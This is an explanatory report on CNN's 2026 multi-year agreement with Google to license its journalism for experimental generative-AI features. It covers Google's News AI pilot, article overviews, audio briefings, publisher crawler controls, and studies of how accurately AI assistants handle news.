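# CNN's Multi-Year Generative AI Content Deal with Google

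## What did CNN and Google announce?

On 15 October 2026 the American news network CNN announced a multi-year agreement with Google. Google pays CNN for wider rights to use its journalism in experimental features built on generative AI, which is software that produces text, speech or images on request. The agreement is part of Google's News AI pilot, which pays publications to take part in tests of AI features built on their content. The pilot had grown to 400 publications by that day, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). Less than five months earlier, CNN had sued another AI company, Perplexity, for copying its work without permission. CNN already had a relationship with Google, whose search engine many readers use to find CNN's stories.

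### The terms

CNN disclosed few details about the deal. In its press release, CNN (2026) called the agreement a "strategic multi-year partnership" and described the exchange in a single sentence: CNN provides "enhanced content rights enabling experimental features in Google products". Editor and Publisher reprinted that sentence in *CNN announces AI partnership with Google*. The stated purpose is to explore how generative AI can "further drive engaged audiences" across CNN's journalism.

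"Enhanced content rights" has no settled legal meaning. CNN uses the phrase for whatever permissions the contract contains. The phrase may not be unique to CNN, since Reuters' *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) also uses it for the other publishers that joined.

Sam Felix, CNN's senior vice president of strategic partnerships and business development, said that CNN was opening "new pathways for audiences" and would be paid for the "delivery and use" of its intellectual property in connection with AI products. Google also uses the word "delivery". MediaPost's *Google Finds Links To Expand News Pilot Beyond 400 Publications* (2026) reports that Google pays publications for the "delivery and use" of their content to develop AI features. Press Gazette quotes an earlier Google statement that it pays publishers for "extended display rights and content delivery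 methods like APIs", which let one computer system send structured data to another. CNN may therefore be sending its stories directly to Google, whose software previously collected them from the site, but neither company has confirmed this.

Felix also argued that Google's work on generative AI "has changed how people discover information and content", and that the same tools would now help CNN find and engage an audience. Felix was speaking for the seller and gave no target or forecast, but did concede that Google had already changed readers' habits.

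The table sets what CNN disclosed beside what it kept back.

| Term | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Multi-year" | The number of years; whether either side may leave early |
| Rights | "Enhanced content rights" | What they add to Google's existing use of CNN's stories; whether Google may train AI models on them |
| Products | "Experimental features in Google products" | Which products, and what the features do |
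| Payment | Google compensates CNN | The amount; whether it is a fixed sum or depends on use |

On the day of the announcement, Katz (2026) reported in *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* that CNN had not disclosed the financial terms, named the products or said whether the agreement includes training rights. Keys (2026) wrote in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* that Google would train its AI tools on CNN's journalism, but the CNN statements quoted in that article contain nothing about training.

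As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a feature that uses CNN's content under the agreement, or to have added anything to the terms. This is only weak evidence that no such feature is in use, because technology companies routinely test features on a small share of users without telling the press.

CNN also has other commercial partners. A CNN spokesperson told Keys that the network "has multiple commercial partnerships and ongoing discussions with responsible industry players", and CNN described the Google agreement as in line with an AI strategy that safeguards its intellectual property. CNN did not name the partners in its statement, but Sicurella (2026) notes in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* that Meta confirmed in late 2025 that it was working with CNN, Fox News and USA Today, among others, to use their reporting in its chatbot's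 answers about the news. The Google agreement is probably non-exclusive, because CNN could hardly be negotiating with more AI companies if it had sold Google exclusive rights to the same uses, though CNN has not said so.

### CNN and its new owner

Ted Turner founded CNN in Atlanta in 1980 as a 24-hour television news channel. It now runs television, streaming and digital news services worldwide. Reuters lists among its businesses CNN International, the documentary label CNN Originals, the consumer subscription All Access, and CNN Newsource, which supplies other broadcasters with reports and footage. CNN (2026) marked the first anniversary of All Access in its October audience report. For the third quarter of 2026, CNN (2026) reported that its prime-time television performance rose 15% from a year earlier, and described itself as the top American news organisation on YouTube and TikTok. CNN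 selected these figures for publicity, and they don't include how many people reach its site through search, which is the most important number for a deal with Google.

According to TheWrap's *CNN Projected to Hit $1.8 Billion in Revenue, $600 Million in Profit*, CNN's then owner, Warner Bros. Discovery, projected in a regulatory filing that the network would take in $1.8 billion in 2026 and make an adjusted profit of $600 million before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. It expected revenue to reach $2.2 billion by 2030, and profit to dip to $500 million in 2027 but otherwise stay at about $600 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How profitable is CNN?* (2026) explains that the owner was counting on streaming and subscriptions for this growth and expected nothing similar from its other traditional networks. It also notes that publishing the figures could stimulate interest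 in CNN. The projections came from a prospective seller in January, before the network changed hands. Based on the 2026 projection, Google would have to pay CNN $18 million a year to add one per cent to CNN's revenue.

Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on Tuesday 6 October 2026, nine days before the Google announcement. The merged company does business as Skydance. *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery Merger Closes* (Parlevliet, 2026) gives its formal name as Skydance Corporation, and its shares are listed in New York under the symbol SKYD. *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* (CBS News, 2026) puts the price at $110 billion, while *CNN now has a new owner* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) puts it at $81 billion; the lower figure most likely leaves out the debts that came with the company. David Ellison, who put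 the merger together, runs Skydance with a co-chief executive, Ynon Kreiz.

Sicurella (2026), in *At long last*, counts five mergers or takeovers involving CNN in thirty years: Time Warner in 1996, AOL in 2001, AT&T in 2018, Discovery in 2022 and now Skydance. The network now shares an owner with a rival, CBS News. Mark Thompson stays on as CNN's head and editor-in-chief. Under a settlement with the states that had challenged the merger, Skydance must also set up a board of five experienced journalists within 180 days to watch over the editorial independence of both newsrooms. Grantham-Philips describes the board's duties as drawing up editorial principles, settling disputes between staff and management, and monitoring ethical standards, and does not mention the sale of content to technology companies.

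Reuters called the Google agreement CNN's first partnership since the takeover and linked it to Ellison's wish to present the combined company as a technology-driven media business. But the talks probably began under the old owner, since nine days is very little time to negotiate a multi-year contract with a company of Google's size, and the News AI pilot had been running since the previous December.

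Skydance has reason to welcome the income. Fischer (2026), in *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*, cites an estimate by the credit-rating agency Fitch that the company carries $87.5 billion of debt. Its managers want to save more than $6 billion. Many long-serving CNN employees left under a voluntary buyout in early December, according to Sicurella (2026), in *CNN employees accept buyout offers after close of merger*. CNN does not publish staff numbers, so it is hard to tell what share of the newsroom they made up. Licensing stories that CNN has already paid to report costs almost nothing, which makes the fee attractive to any owner with heavy debt and a savings target. Nobody at CNN or Skydance has publicly connected the Google agreement with the debt.

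### Four ways to use a news article

Google was copying and displaying CNN's stories in its search results long before October 2026. Distinguishing the basic things an AI company can do with a news article helps show what "enhanced" rights could add. A single invented example illustrates all of them.

Suppose CNN publishes a story headed "Cracks close Harlan River bridge until March". It reports that inspectors have found cracks in two steel girders and that the detour along Route 9 adds 25 minutes. Further down, a county engineer tells CNN's reporter that she warned her superiors about the cracks two years ago. No other outlet has her account.

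**Indexing.** A crawler, software that automatically visits web pages and copies them, fetches the story. Google's systems then add it to the search index, which in its simplest form lists the pages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. The address of CNN's story goes on the lists for "Harlan", "bridge" and "cracks". When somebody searches for those three words, the search engine finds the pages that appear on all three lists and ranks them by how useful it estimates each will be. Modern engines also compare meanings, so a search for "viaduct shut" could turn up the story too. At this stage Google holds a copy, but the reader has not yet seen any of CNN's text.

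When a search engine shows a **snippet**, the results page displays the headline, CNN's name and a line or two from the story, perhaps the sentence about the inspectors and the girders. This tells the reader that the bridge is shut and roughly why. The reader has to click through to CNN's site for the detour or the engineer's warning, and CNN can show advertisements or offer a subscription there. Visits that arrive through a link on another service are called referral traffic. Some readers have always read the snippet and not clicked, but a snippet is short and comes from one page, which limits how much it can replace.

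**Retrieving the story to write an answer.** Suppose a reader asks, "Can I drive over the Harlan bridge tomorrow, and did anyone know about the cracks?" The system searches and selects, say, CNN's story and two pages from local outlets. It gives a language model the text of all three, along with the question and an instruction to answer from that material. The model writes in a new paragraph that the bridge is closed until March, that Route 9 is the detour, and that a county engineer says she gave a warning two years ago. A link to CNN may appear beside the last point. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

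The model does not retain the story after answering, and the next person's question starts a new search. If CNN corrects the reopening date to April, later answers can include the correction as soon as Google refreshes its copy. Google can also log each time it fetches CNN's story, so a contract could, in principle, tie payment to use. The difficulty for CNN is that the answer may contain everything the reader wanted, including the information that only CNN had.

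**Training a model.** The story can also go into the text from which a model learns. Training consists largely of showing the model the opening of a passage, such as "Cracks close Harlan River", and having it assign a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives "bridge", the correct word, a probability of 0.10. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. If the model would now give "bridge" a probability of 0.12, the error has fallen to about 2.12. The software repeats this process over trillions of words.

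One story about one bridge has almost no effect on such a model, but the model would learn more from decades of CNN's reporting, including facts, phrases and how news reports are structured. A model does not store articles as files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared many times in its training data. It also doesn't ordinarily record which article it learned something from, so when an answer draws on training alone, there is no natural place to link to CNN and no simple count of uses on which to base a payment.

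The two AI uses also differ in what happens when a contract ends. Google could stop retrieving CNN's stories the same day, and they would no longer appear in its answers. A model trained on the stories would keep what it had learned for as long as it was in use, even if CNN deleted them from its website. The effects of a multi-year training licence would therefore outlast its term, unless the contract also required Google to retire the models.

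## What is Google's News AI pilot, and how do its features work?

Google has described two features it is testing with the publications it pays under the News AI pilot. Article overviews are short AI-written summaries that accompany a publication's stories in Google News, an app and website that collect headlines from many outlets. Audio briefings are AI-generated spoken programmes about the day's news. CNN has not said whether its stories will appear in either feature, but they are the best available guide to how Google uses the journalism it pays for.

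### From News Showcase to 400 publications

Google was paying publishers for news well before it had AI features to test. In 2020 it launched Google News Showcase, which pays them for stories featured in its news products. Ponsford (2025) reports in *Google announces AI deals with publishers* that Google has distributed at least $1 billion through the scheme worldwide. The payments were nominally for appearing in Google News, but many people saw Showcase as a way for Google to buy goodwill.

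The first public sign of the AI pilot came on 22 July 2025, when Bloomberg News reported that Google hoped to recruit about 20 national news organisations for a licensing project. PYMNTS's *Google Wants to Recruit News Outlets for AI Licensing Project* summarises the story. One of Bloomberg's sources said Google had designed the project around specific products, while a Google spokesperson confirmed only that the company was "exploring and experimenting with new types of partnerships". Google's competitors Perplexity and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were already paying publishers at the time, while Google had comparable agreements only with the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and the discussion site Reddit.

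Google announced the pilot on 10 December 2025. Two of its vice presidents, Stein and Zaidi (2025), in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, named nine participating publications:

- *Der Spiegel* (Germany)
- *El País* (Spain)
- *Folha de S. Paulo* (Brazil)
- Infobae (Argentina)
- *Kompas* (Indonesia)
- *The Guardian* (Britain)
- *The Times of India*
- *The Washington Examiner* and *The Washington Post* (United States)

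The list ended with "among others", so the pilot had more than nine members from the start. Many of them were probably already familiar with Google's contracts. Stein and Zaidi counted more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers as Google's commercial partners in recent years. Ponsford describes the new deals as extending such partnerships, most of which fell under Showcase.

Ponsford also noticed that Google avoided the word "licensing", which other AI companies had used for their deals with publishers. But on 11 February 2026 Jon Slade, chief executive of the *Financial Times*, told a conference in London that the newspaper had signed a deal licensing its journalism "into a series of AI pilot projects". *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes him as adding, "We don't yet know precisely where this will take us." His uncertainty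 fits the vague wording of CNN's announcement eight months later. Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, told the same conference that Google was testing different kinds of deal and planned both a "slightly more scaled approach" and "more focused deals".

On 15 October 2026, Google announced that more than 400 publications had joined the pilot. *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* (Ishii [石井], 2026) lists some of the additions, including Axios, CNN, the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*, and much smaller American outlets such as the *Post and Courier*, the *Texas Tribune*, Oil City News and Shaw Media. Google has not yet brought the pilot to Japan.

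The figure of 400 in the headline of Google's October post is a count of publications rather than companies. A single contract with a group such as Shaw Media, which owns local newspapers in Illinois, can add many titles to the total. The number of publishers that negotiated with Google could be far below 400, and Google has not published it.

It is also uncertain when members joined. Reuters named the *Financial Times* among the publishers that joined in October, although Slade had announced its deal in February. The newspaper may have signed a second agreement, but more likely Google's October list included everyone who had joined since the launch. If so, other publications on the list could also have signed months earlier, including CNN, which made its agreement public on 15 October but may have signed it earlier.

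### Article overviews

Google News gives each outlet a page listing its recent stories. According to PPC Land, a search and advertising trade site, Google has built these pages automatically since March 2025, and publishers can no longer choose the sections, logo or title. *Google is testing AI-powered article overviews on select publications' Google News pages* says that article overviews appear on the pages of participating publications and nowhere else in Google News or Search.

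Glenn Gabe, a consultant who advises websites on search rankings, found the feature on *The Washington Post*'s page the day after the launch. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025) includes his description and screenshot. There was a notice at the top that AI had produced the "Story previews". Users could then read the preview and follow a prominent link to the *Post*'s article.

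A reader who opens CNN's page in Google News might see the headline of the invented bridge story and a link to the full story on CNN's site, along with a few AI-written sentences on the cracks, the detour and the county engineer's warning.

An overview reveals more than a snippet because it can include main points from anywhere in the article, even an exclusive that the reporter placed near the end. But it is simpler than an answer assembled from several websites, because Google knows in advance which article it is summarising and doesn't have to search for, compare or choose between sources. Google hasn't explained the method, but presumably it gives a language model the article's text and an instruction to summarise it.

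Stein and Zaidi wrote that the overviews would give people "more context before they click through". After reading one, someone surprised by the engineer's warning may open the story to learn more, but someone who only wanted to know about the detour has no further reason to visit CNN. The effect on CNN's traffic depends on how many readers there are of each kind. Putting the overviews on CNN's page in Google News probably limits the damage, because people who open that page have already picked CNN over its rivals. However, they are also the readers most likely to have clicked anyway.

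The launch post does not cover how overviews treat subscriber-only articles. This is important to *The Washington Post* and the *Financial Times* because a detailed enough summary of such an article would give readers for free what the newspapers sell.

Computing's *Google launches pilot of AI-powered article overviews on select news* says Google admitted that the feature may reduce click-through rates. Stein and Zaidi's post contains no such admission, and the idea may have begun as a reporter's inference. The inference is reasonable, because a publisher that expected overviews to bring it more visitors would have less need to be paid for allowing them.

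### Audio briefings

The audio briefing reached the Google News app on Android phones in the United States a week after the launch. 9to5Google's *‘Google News Audio Briefing’ rolling out with new Listen tab on Android* describes an early edition, from Wednesday 17 December 2025. A new "Listen" tab in the app opened an audio player. Two synthetic voices, introduced as "your AI hosts", discussed six stories in 13 minutes.

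While a story played, the screen showed its headline, a "See featured article" button and a second button that led to other outlets' coverage of the same event. The listener could go back 15 seconds, skip forward 30 seconds or jump to the next subject, and a menu included a warning that AI can make mistakes. Android Authority's *Google News now reads your headlines aloud, but there’s a catch* (2025) confirms that one tap led to the full article, and adds that people elsewhere could try the feature by changing their region to the United States. ZDNET's later *Google will turn the news into a custom podcast for you* gives a length of about 15 minutes and mentions that the source's logo appears beside each headline. Users could also prioritize or remove specific publications.

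A 13-minute briefing that covers six stories spends a little over two minutes on each. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the hosts would say about 325 words per story, roughly the length of a short news report. A briefing can therefore replace much more of an article than a few sentences on a screen can. A commuter who has heard two minutes about the Harlan River bridge has probably learnt everything in CNN's story that mattered to them.

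The credit is also weaker in practice. The headline, logo and button that the reviewers describe all appear on the screen, but people often listen to audio while they drive, cook or walk with the phone in a pocket. Unless the hosts also name the publication, these listeners may never learn where a story came from. Clicking is also less convenient because they have to stop and look at the phone. But publishers may lose less than the comparison with written summaries suggests, because someone listening in a car was not going to read the article then anyway.

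It is not entirely clear whose journalism goes into a briefing. 9to5Google reports that the featured articles came from publications in the pilot, but the hosts described their material as "sourced from dozens of newsrooms". The pilot may have had dozens of members by then, or the briefing may have combined articles from paid publications with information from others. A later announcement suggests that it combined them. On 20 August 2026, Loew (2026) wrote in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* that users could now choose the topics of their briefings, and that the pilot's publishers made "deeper dives into key stories" possible. Google may be able to mention any outlet's news briefly but need permission to retell an article at length, though it has not confirmed this.

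### How the pilot differs from AI Overviews and the Gemini feeds

Readers find the pilot's features in Google News by opening a publication's page or the Listen tab. The pilot's "article overviews" are easily confused with "AI Overviews," the AI-written answers that Google Search places above its ordinary results. AI Overviews draw on pages from across the web, whether or not Google pays the publications. According to PPC Land, they had more than two billion monthly users by December 2025. AI Mode is a separate, conversational search page that works in a similar way.

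Google also has agreements to supply its chatbot, the Gemini app, with current news. *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results* announced that AP would deliver a feed of real-time information to improve the app's answers. Stein and Zaidi later named three more suppliers, the news agencies Antara of Indonesia and Yonhap of South Korea and the Brazilian newspaper *Estadão*. They listed these agreements separately from the pilot, which has a different purpose. A language model learns nothing new after its training ends, so a chatbot needs a current source to answer a question about this morning's earthquake. AP may also have less to lose from this kind of agreement than CNN would, because a news agency makes its money by selling reports for others to publish.

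| Feature | Where people find it | What Google builds it from | Part of the pilot, as Google describes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article overview | A participating publication's page in Google News | One article | Yes |
| Audio briefing | The Listen tab of the Google News app | Several stories, including articles from pilot members | Yes |
| Discover summary | The news feed in Google's search app | Several publishers' stories about one event | No |
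| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google Search | Pages from across the web | No |
| Answers with real-time news | The Gemini app | Feeds from AP and other suppliers, among other material | No, under separate agreements |

The pilot's boundaries may be changing. On 1 October 2026, two weeks before CNN's announcement, MediaPost published *Google Experimental Pilot Pays Publishers For AI Overviews Content* (2026). The pilot in that headline could be a separate programme or an extension of the News AI pilot. CNN's phrase, "experimental features in Google products", is broad enough to include Search and the Gemini app as well as Google News. Joining the pilot probably does not remove a publication from AI Overviews, since Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that new Google deals prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing.

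### Has the pilot worked?

Google set up the pilot to explore how AI can help "drive more engaged audiences". A year later, it does not appear to have published any figures on how many readers click through from an article overview, how many people listen to the briefings or finish them, or how many subscriptions either feature has led to. Participating publishers may have received some of this information privately, but none appears to have released it.

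In the post that launched the pilot, Stein and Zaidi promoted Preferred Sources, a tool for choosing which outlets appear more often in search results, by reporting that people click through to a site twice as much on average after picking it. This figure is hard to interpret because people pick sites that they already like and may be taking a growing interest in, but it shows that Google tracks clicks closely enough to evaluate a feature. Google has not published a similar figure for article overviews, perhaps because the results are poor, the test is still too small, or the contracts keep the data confidential.

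Google could run a convincing test without much difficulty. It could show article overviews to a random half of the people who open CNN's page and plain headlines to the other half, then compare how many in each group visit CNN, how long they stay and how many later subscribe. Because the groups are random, any large difference between them would be due to the overviews. CNN cannot run this test itself because Google controls the product and CNN can only count the visitors who arrive.

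Publications could have joined for the payment alone, so the growth to 400 members isn't evidence of success with readers either. Soon after the launch, when others worried that the summaries would reduce visits to the *Post*, Gabe noted that "at least they are being paid."

### Can readers rely on the credit and the summary?

Stein and Zaidi promised that the features would "include clear attribution and link to articles". The promise does not cover whether the article supports what the AI has written under a news organisation's name, which matters just as much to that organisation. No independent test of article overviews or audio briefings appears to exist, so the evidence has to come from other AI products that handle news.

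The largest study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, which led the research. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Before each question, the broadcaster asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible.

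Journalists from the broadcasters then assessed 2,709 answers. They judged whether each answer was accurate, whether the cited sources supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster, and whether it gave enough context. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

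Gemini did much worse than the others.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34% instead of 45%, given that each assistant gave almost the same number of answers.

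Gemini made several errors in one answer when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It presented a joke from one of Radio France's satirical programmes as the broadcaster's serious reporting, and it changed the wording of a quotation. The link that should have led to Radio France went to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, and the video contained none of the information in the answer. Radio France's reviewer complained that the chatbot was spreading false information under the broadcaster's name.

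The study has limits. The reviewers knew they were assessing AI, and they worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were using. Those organisations want regulators to act against AI companies. The assistants were also asked to prefer one broadcaster, which ordinary users seldom do, and this may have led them to cite that broadcaster for claims they had found elsewhere. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the findings. The 45% includes answers whose main fault was a missing or unsuitable link, which is a real failing but does not misrepresent the news. The 20% with significant accuracy problems is closer to what most readers would understand by "misrepresent".

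The results are also dated, because AI companies have since replaced the models tested. The assistants were already improving at the time. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, though for Gemini it was about half. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat appears to have followed by early December 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures when it called for stricter rules in July.

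Above all, the EBU and BBC tested general assistants, not either of the pilot's features. The difference matters most for sourcing, where Gemini failed most often. An assistant can go wrong when it finds sources, combines them or links each claim to the right one. An article overview starts from one known article on the publication's own page. Ordinary software can supply the link instead of the model, so links to the wrong newspaper should be rare. The 72% rate of serious sourcing problems is therefore a poor estimate for article overviews.

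A model could still introduce errors in the text itself, such as an altered quotation or a dropped qualification, while summarising a single article. It might write that an engineer "proved" her superiors ignored the cracks when CNN reported only that she says she warned them. Audio briefings carry more risk than written overviews because they combine several stories and present them as a conversation. The two hosts must comment on the news to sound natural, and their comments may have no basis in the article on the screen.

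In August 2026, the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse. This suggests that quality depends on the product as well as the company, so a good result for the Gemini app would not show how well Google's summaries work elsewhere.

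In another test of AI Overviews, cited by Columbia Journalism Review, the *New York Times* found that one in ten answers was incorrect. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a failure of judgement, in which chatbots get their facts right but leave out context and so lend some respectability to conspiracy theories. A summary of one well-edited article should have less of this problem if it keeps the journalist's context.

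Timing may be a more serious problem for news. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a series of reports on chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, Full Fact followed five leading models for ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. News articles also change. After a correction, an article overview would stay wrong until Google refreshed it, and nobody could correct an audio briefing that a listener had already heard.

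Readers are likely to place part of the blame for such an error on the publication. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU and BBC, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained mistakes. Clear attribution can therefore hurt CNN's reputation as well as help it, because its logo also appears with faulty summaries. Listeners to the audio briefing can send Google feedback from the player's menu. Stein and Zaidi's post does not mention any way for an editor to check a summary before readers see it, or to have a faulty one removed.

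## What may Google do with CNN's journalism under the deal?

CNN and Google have kept their contract private, but Google publishes the rules it applies to every website. These rules show how much Google could already do with CNN's stories before the deal, and so what CNN still had to sell. They state only what Google permits itself, which may differ from what copyright law permits.

### What Google could do without a contract

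Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for the search index. CNN can tell it to stay away from some or all of its site in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may visit. Google promises that its common crawlers "always respect" these instructions. But the file only governs visits, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* points out. To take a page out of the search results, CNN would have to add a "noindex" instruction to the page itself. A news site that wants readers will rarely turn Googlebot away or remove its pages from search.

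Other instructions limit the extract that Google shows. Google's *AI features and your website* lists "nosnippet", which forbids any extract, "max-snippet", which caps its length, and "data-nosnippet", which marks a passage that Google should not show. In the invented bridge story, CNN could mark the sentences about the engineer's warning and still let Google quote the line about the cracked girders. These limits also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, but a page that uses "nosnippet" to stay out of AI answers loses its ordinary extract too.

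Google explains that AI Overviews and AI Mode retrieve their material from its search index, so for a long time a site that let Google index its pages and show extracts from them also supplied material for its AI answers. After pressure from the British competition regulator, Google began testing a separate switch for AI answers on 3 June 2026, which it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The switch had reached all websites worldwide by 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). That was six weeks before CNN announced its deal. CNN could have left AI Overviews without leaving Search if it signed in October, but it may not have had that option if it signed months earlier.

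Google's *Search generative AI control* says the switch is set to "include" by default for every site. An owner who chooses "exclude" removes the site's links and text from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, usually within a few days, and the site gets no visits from those features. The choice doesn't affect the site's ranking elsewhere in Search. It applies to a whole site or to a section that the owner has registered separately, so CNN could exclude its politics pages and keep the rest. Control over individual pages is due in March 2027.

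The switch protects CNN's pages better than the news they report. Google warns that content from other sites will still appear and may be similar to CNN's. If a local newspaper had rewritten CNN's report of the engineer's warning, an AI Overview could still describe the warning and link to the newspaper.

Opting out may also reduce CNN's visibility in Top Stories, a row of links to current news articles that Google sometimes places inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, a company that sells tracking data to publishers, found this placement in 15.5% of the American trending-news results where it saw Top Stories, according to Search Engine Journal. NewzDash's chief executive, John Shehata, expects sites that opt out to disappear from the rows inside AI Overviews. Google has not confirmed this, and NewzDash has not published its sample size. CNN would have trouble estimating the loss in advance, because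 Google's report on AI features shows how often a site's pages appeared in them but not how many people clicked.

Google-Extended, another setting in robots.txt, covers the Gemini app and the training of Gemini models. Despite its place in that file, it doesn't keep any crawler away. Google still collects the pages for Search, and the setting limits what else it may do with them. Two lines refuse permission for a whole site:

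```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Google told the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, that a publisher can also apply the setting to single directories. But according to PPC Land, the setting controls both the training of "future generations" of Gemini models and retrieval for answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers. CNN could not use it to refuse training while still appearing in Gemini's answers. Because the training restriction covers only future models, it does not affect those Google has already trained.

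Google-Extended seems to cover more than it used to. In May 2026, Google still described it as a way to limit training and retrieval outside Search, in "some of Google's other systems". On the help page for the new switch, Google tells site owners to use Google-Extended to limit training of the models behind Search's AI features as well. Google still reserves the right to use any site's content to improve Search in general, for instance to understand the language of people's queries.

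| Google's use of a story | The publisher's control | Main drawback for the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | robots.txt to stop visits; "noindex" to remove a page | The site loses search visitors |
| Snippets | "nosnippet", "max-snippet", "data-nosnippet" | Search results tell readers less |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Search generative AI control; snippet limits | No links or visits from these features |
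| Answers in the Gemini app | Google-Extended | Also refuses training |
| Training of Gemini models | Google-Extended | Also refuses use in Gemini's answers; no effect on existing models |
| Article overviews in Google News | None listed; publications take part by contract | No payment without a contract |

### Which of these uses had CNN refused?

There is little evidence on whether CNN blocks Google from crawling its journalism to train AI. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* lists CNN as blocking training crawlers, some of the crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question, and Perplexity's indexing crawler. BuzzStream counts Google-Extended among the training crawlers, but a "yes" for the group may only mean that CNN blocks some of them. Spyglasses' *Is AI Blocking Your Best Media Placements?*, an undated page from a software vendor, says CNN blocks training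 crawlers from Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, ByteDance, Common Crawl and OpenAI. It does not list Google in CNN's entry, although it does in the entry for the *New York Times*.

CNN would not be unusual if it had made an exception for Google. Search Engine Journal reports that publishers blocked Google-Extended less often than any other training crawler in BuzzStream's data on 100 leading British and American news sites. Some may have worried that blocking it would hurt their ranking in Search, though Google says it has no effect.

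The value of a training clause would depend on whether CNN had blocked Google-Extended. If it hadn't, Google's own policy already allowed it to train on CNN's public pages without paying, so a clause would mainly give Google protection from a lawsuit and access to material not on the public web. If CNN had blocked the setting, the clause would grant permission it had previously refused, and CNN could reasonably have asked for much more money.

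Even an up-to-date copy of CNN's robots.txt would not show what the contract contains. In July 2026 FT Strategies, the consultancy arm of the *Financial Times*, compared publishers' robots.txt files with their known AI deals and found several mismatches. *El País*, for example, blocks Perplexity's crawler although the newspaper's owner has a partnership with Perplexity. A publisher can block all crawlers in its robots.txt and still privately give one company access through a direct feed or a dedicated crawler. Google has "special-case" crawlers for products that have an agreement with the site they visit.

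Publishers may soon get another way to refuse AI training on their work. On 30 October 2026, two weeks after CNN's announcement, Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation recorded that the company intends to support a shared, machine-readable signal for preferences about such training. If several AI companies recognised the signal, publishers would not need to list each company's crawler by name.

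### What Google reportedly asked of pilot members

On 25 June 2026, Ann Gehan of the technology news site The Information wrote in *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing* that Google was "tightening the screws" on news publishers. In the months before, Google had offered them places in the News AI pilot, with promotion through article overviews in Google News and the Gemini app. Google's launch post had mentioned only Google News.

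PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* summarises the terms that Gehan described. In return for a place in the pilot, Google wanted broad rights to use a publisher's content, which could include training its AI models. Publishers that stayed out would eventually lose the annual fee Google paid them to feature their articles in Google News, because Google planned to end that scheme. The scheme's description fits News Showcase, Google's older payment programme.

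If the report is right, Google was offering publishers a worse choice than the pilot's public description suggests. A newspaper that declined would lose fee income it may already have budgeted for, and could replace it only by granting wider rights. Whether CNN received such a fee is not public.

The report rests on a single unnamed source, who may have seen only one draft contract or may have worked for a publisher that hoped publicity would improve Google's offer. "Could include" is also a weak phrase. It might mean that a clause mentioned training, or was broad enough for a lawyer to read training into it. In the reply that PYMNTS quotes, Google's spokesperson did not address the rights or the fee, but repeated the pilot's official aim and said that Google had been expanding its partnerships through the pilot as people's news preferences changed. Google would have had good reason to deny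 a false claim that it demanded training rights, so the lack of a denial slightly strengthens the report.

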